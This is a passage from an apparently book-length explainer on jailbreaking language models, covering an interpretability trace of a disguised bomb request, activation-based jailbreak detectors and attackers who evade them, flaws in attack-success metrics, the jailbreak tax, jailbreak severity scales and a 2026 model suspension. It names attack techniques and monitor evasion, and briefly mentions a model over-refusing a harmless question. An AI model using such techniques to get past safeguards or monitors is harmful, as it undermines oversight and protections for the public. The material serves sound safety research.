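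The research described so far averages over many prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) followed a single jailbreak step by step through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical position. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the real model.

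When someone asked directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and for making things together activated features for making a bomb. These activated features for harmful requests in general, which led to a refusal. The jailbreak disguised the word "bomb" so that Claude had to work it out. Claude wrote the word, began to explain how to make one, and then refused at the start of the next sentence.

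The trace offers an explanation for the delay. Separate features supplied pieces of the disguised word, and no feature for the whole word was active until the model had written it. Even then, the model did not connect the word with the request, and the features for making a bomb became active only when it restated the request in its reply. By then it was in the middle of a sentence, where the probability of switching to a refusal was about 5 percent. The model's tendency to write grammatical, consistent text kept it going until the sentence ended.

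The researchers tested the missing connection by activating a bomb-making feature earlier, just after the model had written the word "bomb". The features for harmful requests became active, and the model could then refuse at once. Activating general features for bombs never raised the probability of refusal above 6 percent. For this one prompt, the experiment provides causal evidence that the model complied because it failed to combine two pieces of information it already had.

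Other parts of the explanation are weaker. Features that mark a new sentence seemed to help the model start refusing. When the researchers switched these features off and held the attention patterns fixed, the model refused directly, but when they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. An important part of the mechanism was therefore in the attention patterns, which the method does not trace. Lindsey and colleagues also report that they get a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from these successes.

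In a failed jailbreak of the same model, the pressure for consistency favored refusal instead of compliance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary, describes a prompt that spelled out the word "bomb" in separate letters. Claude refused, as expected. It also refused when the researchers changed the question to how one might detect a bomb, and its reply wrongly implied that they had asked how to create one. Once it had begun to refuse, the model went on to name something it would normally refuse. The odd spelling had made over-refusal more likely, perhaps because it looked like jailbreaks from the model's training, but the reason was not clear from the trace.

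Qi and colleagues had measured how a reply's opening influences what follows in models with 7 billion parameters, and these two cases show a similar influence in a commercial product. Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered after one sentence, though, so its safety training apparently reached beyond the first few tokens. Two prompts are too few to show how often either pattern occurs, and neither case involves a model that reasons about a policy before it answers.

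### Detecting jailbreaks from internal activity

A signal can help detect a failure even if it doesn't cause it. If a model's internal state indicates that a request is harmful but its reply does not, a monitor could read that state directly. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector from the harmfulness signal. On requests that had jailbroken a Qwen2 model through persuasion, it was correct 75 percent of the time, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognize unsafe content, was correct 17.8 percent of the time.

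*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts form distinct patterns in the layers of several open-weight models. It also warns that a layer where the two are easy to tell apart may not be the layer that makes a jailbreak work. A further experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had already been removed. Skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak patterns blocked 78 percent of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94 percent of harmless prompts. The result shows that these layers matter for producing an answer to a jailbreak prompt, but it cannot explain why a safety-trained model fails to refuse, because the model tested no longer had its refusals.

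Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Zhang and colleagues tested one that compares a prompt's internal activity with a refusal direction, and gave an attacker full knowledge of it. The attacker found prompts that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection 78 percent of the time on Llama 2 and 90 percent on Vicuna. This result would be expected if a single direction captures only part of what happens inside the model.

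Their own detector records which known prompts a new prompt most resembles at each layer. Harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones in later layers. On Llama 2, the detector caught 95 percent of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5 percent of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Against an attacker who knew how it worked, it still caught 85 percent of jailbreaks on Vicuna.

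Those rates come from tests with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but jailbreaks make up a much smaller share of real traffic. If 100 prompts in a million were jailbreaks, a detector with the same rates would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged prompt would be impractical, but a company could use the detector to choose which ones get a slower, more careful check. OpenAI already uses internal activations this way in its two larger GPT-5.6 models, so such monitoring is practical in large commercial systems. However, the published tests of how well it withstands a determined attacker come mostly from models with about 7 billion parameters.

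## What counts as a successful jailbreak

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which it worked. If a jailbreak gets answers to 40 of the 50 requests in a test, the rate is 80 percent. The rate depends on the jailbreak and the model, but also on which requests the researchers chose, how many times they tried each one, and how they decided whether an answer counted as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons prove little because the rates measure different things.

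### The requests

One widely used study introduced 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of major AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, the models it tested answered 31 to 52 percent of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. Under the four conditions, answering a permitted question is not a jailbreak, but it still raises the success rate.

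Other test sets have different faults. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in a popular set called AdvBench, so a single weakness can count 24 times. Another set includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Souly and colleagues collected 313 requests that leading models refused when asked plainly and that had answers a person could check.

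### The number of attempts

Many studies count a request as a success if any attempt at it worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A method that works on 1 percent of attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Counting any success in 100 attempts as a jailbreak therefore raises the reported success rate from 1 percent to about 63 percent, even though the method hasn't improved.

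*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) reported 89 percent success for its method on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the paper's method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the rival got one reply. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

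Real attempts are rarely independent with a fixed probability, partly because some requests are much harder to unblock than others. Suppose a method succeeds on 1 percent of single attempts across 100 requests. If every request has a 1 percent chance, 100 attempts at each will unblock about 63 of them. If ten requests have a 10 percent chance and the other 90 have none, the single-attempt rate is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts at each will unblock only ten. This variation always makes the simple formula overestimate the attacker's success.

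Attackers who learn from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. Resending the same prompt gains nothing if the model is set to always give its most probable reply, because all 100 attempts get the same result. On a commercial service, repeated attempts may also get the account suspended.

Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply without any jailbreak technique. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to a small Llama 2 model. None succeeded on a single attempt. After 100 attempts at each, an automated judge counted half the requests as successes, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83 percent with 50 attempts, using a setting that made the replies unusually random. They reused a set of 160 requests from an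 original study, and some of their successes came from harmless requests in that set. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in the original study had scored below 60 percent on the same model with about 50 attempts. A new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

### Three meanings of success

Suppose a model is forbidden to explain how to make paper hats, and three people try to jailbreak it. The first gets only a cheerful reply that paper hats are fun. The second learns that the brim takes two folds, a detail the policy forbids but that isn't enough to make a hat. The third gets complete, correct instructions. A test that looks only for refusals would count three successes, a test for forbidden content would count two, and a test for useful help would count one.

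Published studies have used all of these standards and several in between. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria behind seven well-known attacks. Zou and colleagues, whose attack searches automatically for meaningless strings, checked replies for refusal phrases. Others asked a language model whether the reply answered the question, how harmful it was, or how badly it broke OpenAI's policy. Huang and colleagues propose a strict rule that counts an attack as successful only if the model understands the harmful request and answers it completely. That rule excludes empty replies, but also a partial answer that supplies the one step an attacker was missing.

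Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT scores each reply on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal sets "refused" to 1 and the score to 0. Otherwise a second language model, the judge, rates how specific and how convincing the reply is. This scoring comes closer to measuring usefulness, but a convincing answer can be wrong. Detailed, confident folding instructions that produce a paper boat instead of the requested shape could score well if the judge knows no more about folding than the model being tested. Even a correct answer may add nothing to what a web search offers, but that concerns how serious the jailbreak is.

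### How far judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. They searched for refusal phrases, used a classifier trained on human preferences, and had a language model apply the StrongREJECT criteria. The table gives average success rates for four of the attacks, in percent.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
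|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Nested fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

Translation ranked first of the eight on two of the measures and last on the third. Of 50 translated replies the researchers read, 31 had merely translated the request back into English. The trained classifier scored translation far higher than the StrongREJECT judge did and fiction far lower, so neither was consistently stricter. Part of the difference may come from how each method chose among several replies to the same request.

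Hong and colleagues removed that complication by judging the same saved replies twice with a classifier from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test. The classifier takes a reply and a description of the forbidden behaviour. When the description was the attacker's disguised prompt, it labelled between 83 and 94 percent of the replies harmful, depending on the batch. When the description was the original request, it labelled between 3 and 18 percent harmful. Another judge, which saw only the replies, labelled between 27 and 61 percent harmful. The researchers did not compare these results with human judgements, so it is unclear which is most accurate.

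*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately. It agreed with the human labels 92.3 percent of the time on one set and 95.2 percent on the other. StrongREJECT came second on both.

The second set is harder because it contains only replies without an explicit refusal. People counted just 73 of its 330 replies as successes, which is a good reason to distrust any test that looks only for refusals. One judge was right about 85.5 percent of the replies in this set, a modest improvement over the 78 percent it would have got by calling every reply a failure. More than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. The teams behind two of the six judges also created the two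 sets, and may have built their own idea of success into both the judges and the sets.

A judge's errors can make equally safe models look different. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have a true jailbreak success rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. For the first model, the judge counts 76 percent of successful jailbreaks and 16 percent of failed ones as successes. For the second, it counts 90 percent and 30 percent. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

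Repeated attempts increase the effect of false positives on the measured success rate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly counts 1 percent of its replies as successes. If those errors are independent and one success is enough to count a request as jailbroken, 100 attempts at each request will produce a measured success rate of 63 percent.

### Useless answers and the jailbreak tax

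Souly and colleagues began to doubt published success rates when they tried to reproduce one. An earlier study had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43 percent of the time on GPT-4, and had printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives. The Scots Gaelic attack is the same kind of attack as the translations that supposedly succeeded 79 percent of the time on GPT-4.

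"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared automated scoring methods with the ratings of five paid people, who rated 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human ratings by an average of 0.48, while the paper's own method, StrongREJECT, overestimated them by 0.01.

One possible explanation was that jailbreaks make models less capable. The researchers tested this with Dolphin, a model retrained to remove its refusals. Since Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, a jailbreak can change only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to lower both that quality and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

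Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. It is hard to mark bomb-making instructions, so they trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as

(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

counting only questions that the jailbroken model actually answered. The original 70-billion-parameter model got 93.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems right. A tax of 91 percent, which PAIR imposed in one test, would leave it with about 8 percent.

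The tax varied widely among the eight attacks, even among those with similar success rates. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly. Countermanding the instruction to refuse did not reduce it at all, so the loss came from the other attacks and not from teaching the model to refuse. The researchers also reworded mathematics problems to sound criminal, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training made it refuse them. Some attacks got an answer over 99 percent of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26 percent.

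Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for a 405-billion-parameter model as for smaller ones. Later evidence from Anthropic suggests that the tax is lower for more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7 percent.

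The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study encoded the text, and more capable models are better at decoding it. The attack that reduced performance most in the earlier study had another model rewrite the question, and even a capable model may be unable to recover details lost in the rewriting.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a longer task, the loss was about 40 percent. But the strongest automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance on the biology questions by only about 2 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. They studied only Claude models and assumed that results on harmless questions also apply to dangerous ones, but it would be riskier for a developer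 to assume the opposite.

### Confused models and reversed rankings

A low success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the disguised request. Hong and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's replies to plain harmful requests with its replies to the same requests under attack. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2 percent of the plain requests but only 24.8 percent on average under 16 attacks. Someone who saw only the second figure might overestimate the model's safety.

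Attacks turned harmful answers harmless in 20.3 percent of cases for the study's five small open-weight models, compared with 4.2 percent for six models, including GPT-5.2, that the researchers tested with only black-box access. Attacks turned safe answers harmful at similar rates, 21.2 percent for the small models and 20.4 percent for the others. The small models' apparent resistance to some attacks was therefore partly due to incompetence, which a more capable successor might not share.

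Rankings of attacks are also unstable. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, repeated rewording had a success rate of 64 percent, compared with 32 percent for nested fiction. When they gave the fiction attack five attempts instead of one and cut rewording from five separate searches to one, fiction led by 66 percent to 16. Hong and colleagues changed only the helper model that wrote the prompts for another attack, and that attack's success rate against the same target ranged from 27 to 61 percent. When they grouped attacks by type, leaving out a single method sometimes reversed the order of the groups.

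### Questions to ask about a success rate

A reader who sees that a jailbreak "works 90 percent of the time" should ask:

- Does the developer's policy really forbid the requests, and how often does the model answer them when someone asks plainly, with the same number of attempts?
- Is the figure a share of requests or of attempts, and how does it change as the attempts increase?
- Did a success mean no refusal, some forbidden content, or an answer that would help someone do harm?
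- Has anyone compared the judge with human ratings for this model and this attack, and did the same judge also guide the attack?
- How good are the jailbroken answers compared with what the model can do when it is willing to help?
- How many requests did the test include? With 50 requests and a rate near 50 percent, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 14 percentage points either way.

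## How serious a jailbreak is

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak can do. A jailbreak that works every time can do little harm if it unblocks only what any search engine would supply, while one that works once in a hundred attempts might give a criminal something no other tool offers. In June 2026, a disagreement over the seriousness of one jailbreak led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

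### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. The scheme relies on the idea of a safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Suppose a developer forbids instructions for paper hats and, to be safe, sets its classifier to block most questions about folding paper. A user who gets past the classifier and learns to fold a paper boat has found a minor jailbreak, because the request falls within the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gives the user instructions for one kind of hat, while a universal jailbreak works for almost any hat.

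The paper-boat case is not a jailbreak under the four conditions, since the policy does not forbid boats, but Anthropic counts it as one because a safeguard failed. Anthropic usually rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only a few things with them.

Breadth matters partly because a serious attack takes many steps, while a one-off toxic remark takes only one successful answer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests safeguards for leading developers, uses "universal" for jailbreaks that help a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs 20 answers and has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one, with no retries, the chance of getting all 20 is only 12 percent.

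A method that unblocks every step of one kind of attack but nothing else would be universal by Davies's definition but arguably narrow by Anthropic's. Neither definition requires the method to work on more than one model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but only Fable 5 had the full set of safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

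Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might exploit. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on Friday, 12 June, issued an export control directive, citing national security. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

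Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the US directive took effect at once and the company could not verify its users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the US use of export controls on AI.

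Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but the company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, explains the fear that if a jailbreak can make a leading model produce hacking tools, those tools could reach the wrong hands. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who heard that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within three days had good reason to ask how much of that ability was now available.

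Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were few, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that a standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

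### What the tests on weaker models showed

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and ran the same tasks on other models. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities and involved only routine defensive work. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed parts of the report, said much the same on the podcast *Three Buddy Problem*, according to Resilient Cyber.

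The tests are good evidence that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because someone might have used the same prompts on a different codebase and found flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic states that the technique did not expose that ability, but the comparisons it published cover only the results in Amazon's report.

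The exploit code also doesn't fit the "minor" category well. When Anthropic later listed the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block, it put exploit development under "high-risk dual use", well outside the safety margin. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic had mentioned only the vulnerabilities. The demonstration may have been too simple to be dangerous, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too. That defence is sensible, but it depends on what other models can do, and the classifier may still have missed something it was meant to block.

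Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 could also find the same vulnerabilities, so the change probably did little to hinder attackers unless that model's own safeguards stopped them. It did make Fable 5 harder to misuse in this way, and such misuse was the government's stated concern, as Anthropic understood it.

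Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The safeguards had changed in the meantime, so the government's decision does not show that it had accepted Anthropic's view of the original jailbreak.

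### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
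|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work on the first or second try |
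| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain depends on the expertise a jailbreak gives the attacker, while ease of weaponization depends on the prompting skill it requires. Suppose an expert in prompting spends weeks refining a prompt until the model produces an attack worthy of a leading hacker. The jailbreak scores high on capability gain because the output is expert work, but low on ease of weaponization because getting it took an expert in prompting. If the model instead produced 50 candidate attacks and only two worked, the capability gain would be lower, because the attacker would need the expertise to pick out those two.

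The sum of the four scores places a jailbreak in one of five bands: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a Critical jailbreak would be 5³, or 125, times as serious as a Low one. On a scale like this, adding scores resembles multiplying the quantities behind them, just as log a + log b = log (a × b). That makes some sense, because a technique that is twice as useful and works on twice as many targets could do roughly four times the damage.

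If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated Informational, the lowest band, however broad, easy or well known it is. This band therefore includes a famous prompt that reliably unblocks something anyone could find with a free tool.

Assessors can raise the band from this calculation if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is severe enough to require action, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is available soon; or the jailbreak combines with others to create a greater risk. The rule against lowering the band makes it harder for a developer to explain away an inconvenient result. It does less to stop a developer from choosing low scores in the first place, and a zero for capability gain determines the calculated band by itself.

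### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the scale works. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs used to record their activity. Attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's servers.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. The same jailbreak used to find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

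Written as a formula, with A for the attacker's success at a task,

capability gain = P(A | jailbroken model and other tools) − P(A | other tools alone)

In an invented example, an attacker in 2021 might have had an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw with the jailbroken model and a 1 percent chance without it, a gain of 79 percentage points. Today a free scanner might find the flaw 99 percent of the time, so the model could add at most one percentage point. The model gives the same answer in both cases, but the gain is smaller because the chance of success without it, the second term of the formula, has risen.

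The example also shows that the rule against lowering a score only prevents assessors from going below the band calculated at a given time. A new assessment years later can produce a lower band. It can presumably produce a higher one too, because an old jailbreak would become more valuable to an attacker if other developers strengthened their safeguards and public tools disappeared.

If Anthropic's account of its tests is right, the Amazon finding would probably have scored zero for capability gain and landed in the lowest band. Officials might still have disagreed, but an agreed scale would have focused the dispute on whether weaker models could do the same things, which both sides could have investigated.

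### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. The clearest difference between the two proposals is that the Forum's has no separate heading for discoverability.

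One argument for leaving discoverability out of the severity rating is that a low score may last only a day, because a secret technique becomes public as soon as somebody posts it. The jailbreak's other properties do not change when this happens. The argument for including it is that a developer with ten jailbreaks to fix should usually start with one that criminals already have. Perhaps the best compromise is to report discoverability beside the severity rating and update it separately.

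An older scheme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, counts how many models and vendors a technique affects, so a jailbreak that works on ten models rates higher than one that works on a single model. This is compatible with Anthropic's scale, on which a jailbreak matters less when other models can do the same thing, because the two schemes measure different situations. Jailbreaking an eleventh model achieves little if ten others already answer the question freely. 0DIN's count covers the case where all eleven refuse until someone uses the same technique on them, a problem no single company can fix.

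All these proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber warns that CVSS became a poor guide to what organizations should fix, because a base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based deadlines for government bodies with a method based partly on such factors.

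Anthropic's scale has a similar gap. Its four axes describe the technique but not where the model runs, and the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers by itself than in one that answers customers' questions. A developer cannot know how every customer uses its model, so customers would have to adjust the ratings for their own uses. Resilient Cyber notes that most organizations never made that kind of adjustment for CVSS.

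### Choosing the baseline

Capability gain is the most important part of these schemes and the hardest to measure. The measured gain depends on which other tools the jailbroken model is compared with, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of this baseline an open question. The baseline could include only search engines and textbooks, or it could add commercial models, or even models that someone has already jailbroken.

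The broadest of these baselines can give dangerous jailbreaks a score of zero. Suppose two rival models can each help someone carry out a dangerous attack, no other tool can, and a jailbreak exists for each model. The first developer can say its jailbreak adds nothing because an attacker could jailbreak the second model instead, and the second developer can say the same about the first. Both jailbreaks then score zero, even though together they have made the attack available to everyone. Anthropic avoided this problem in June by pointing out that other models found the vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Even with that comparison, a careless developer who releases a model that answers freely lowers the score of every similar jailbreak elsewhere.

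A defender of capability gain can reply that developers need to know this when deciding what to fix, because blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. This is convincing as a rule for setting priorities, but it does not show that publicly available tools are safe as a whole.

Comparisons with recent models can also hide gradual change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative assessments, in which developers infer a new model's risk by comparing it with models they have already evaluated. If each model were 10 percent more useful to attackers than the last, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the models would be about 2.6 times as useful (1.1¹⁰). A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would reveal the increase.

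Developers already use something like a fixed baseline when deciding how strongly to protect a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), they set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model that reaches one could enable serious harm without them. Such a threshold does not have to change whenever a rival releases a better model.

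### Novices, experts and small gains

Anthropic's scale gives the highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts. Whether experts or novices pose the greater danger depends partly on how many of each there are:

extra successful attacks = number of attackers × increase in each attacker's chance of success

Suppose a jailbreak raises each of 50 experts' chance of carrying out an attack from 20 to 40 percent. That produces ten extra attacks on average. Another jailbreak that raises the chance for each of 100,000 novices from zero to 0.01 percent also produces ten. Measuring severity only by how much help each person receives would miss the second danger.

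The usual reason for concentrating on experts is that their attacks can do far more damage, especially if they find a new flaw in software that millions of people use. Ease of weaponization and discoverability also capture some of the danger from novices, because they reflect how many people could use a jailbreak. But neither axis counts if an assessor has given the jailbreak zero for capability gain. Separate scores for novices, skilled criminals and state-backed groups would make the judgement clearer, but would also complicate the scale.

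Small gains can also add up within one attack. If an attack has five stages, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). A jailbreak that raises the chance at one stage to 60 percent increases this only to just under 4 percent. Five such jailbreaks, one for each stage, increase it to about 8 percent (0.6⁵). Anthropic's provision for raising the rating of jailbreaks that work together addresses this case, but only if the assessors know about all of them and have not already dismissed each one as Informational.

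The seriousness of a jailbreak is also harder to judge because defenders use many of the same answers to repair their systems. Anthropic therefore tries to block Fable 5 only from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. This baseline changes as other models improve, so a request that Fable 5 should refuse in June might be acceptable by December.

### Who does the grading

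Anthropic's newest models were off the market when it judged the Amazon jailbreak to be minor, and it had an obvious interest in getting them back. This does not make its tests wrong, and it made them easier to challenge by naming the other models. The same conflict of interest will arise whenever a developer grades a jailbreak of its own product. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a related weakness in companies' broader safety frameworks, which sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

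Resilient Cyber recommends that an independent body own the scale, and suggests a scoring project at OWASP, the software security foundation. Its author is a founding member of that project, so this recommendation also comes from an interested party. The argument for independence is still sound, since few people would trust a software company with sole authority to rate its own flaws.

Developers have information that outsiders lack. To measure capability gain, an assessor needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards, and few people had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic has promised government partners earlier access to both models and safeguards, which would help them reach their own conclusions.

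Outsiders can test breadth more easily. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found cheap universal jailbreaks for two of the models but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were strong, although FAR.AI tested them after the suspension and also tests models for many developers before release.

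Government assessors don't fully solve the problem either. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its own framework for evaluating advanced AI in August 2026 but is not publishing it. Keeping the standard confidential may keep useful details from attackers, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether officials apply it consistently, and a developer from predicting which jailbreak might lead to another suspension.

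## Whether safeguards can be made to hold

When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Fable 5 would return, it wrote that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Three theoretical papers support parts of that view with proofs. But a proof that a jailbreak exists doesn't show how long it takes to find, and a developer may be satisfied if the search takes more time or money than most attackers have. Evidence about how hard jailbreaks are to find comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

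### Behaviour that training makes rare

In the paper-hat example, safety training cut the chance of getting the folding steps to 2 percent but not to zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that any chance above zero can be enough for an attacker. Their argument runs as follows:

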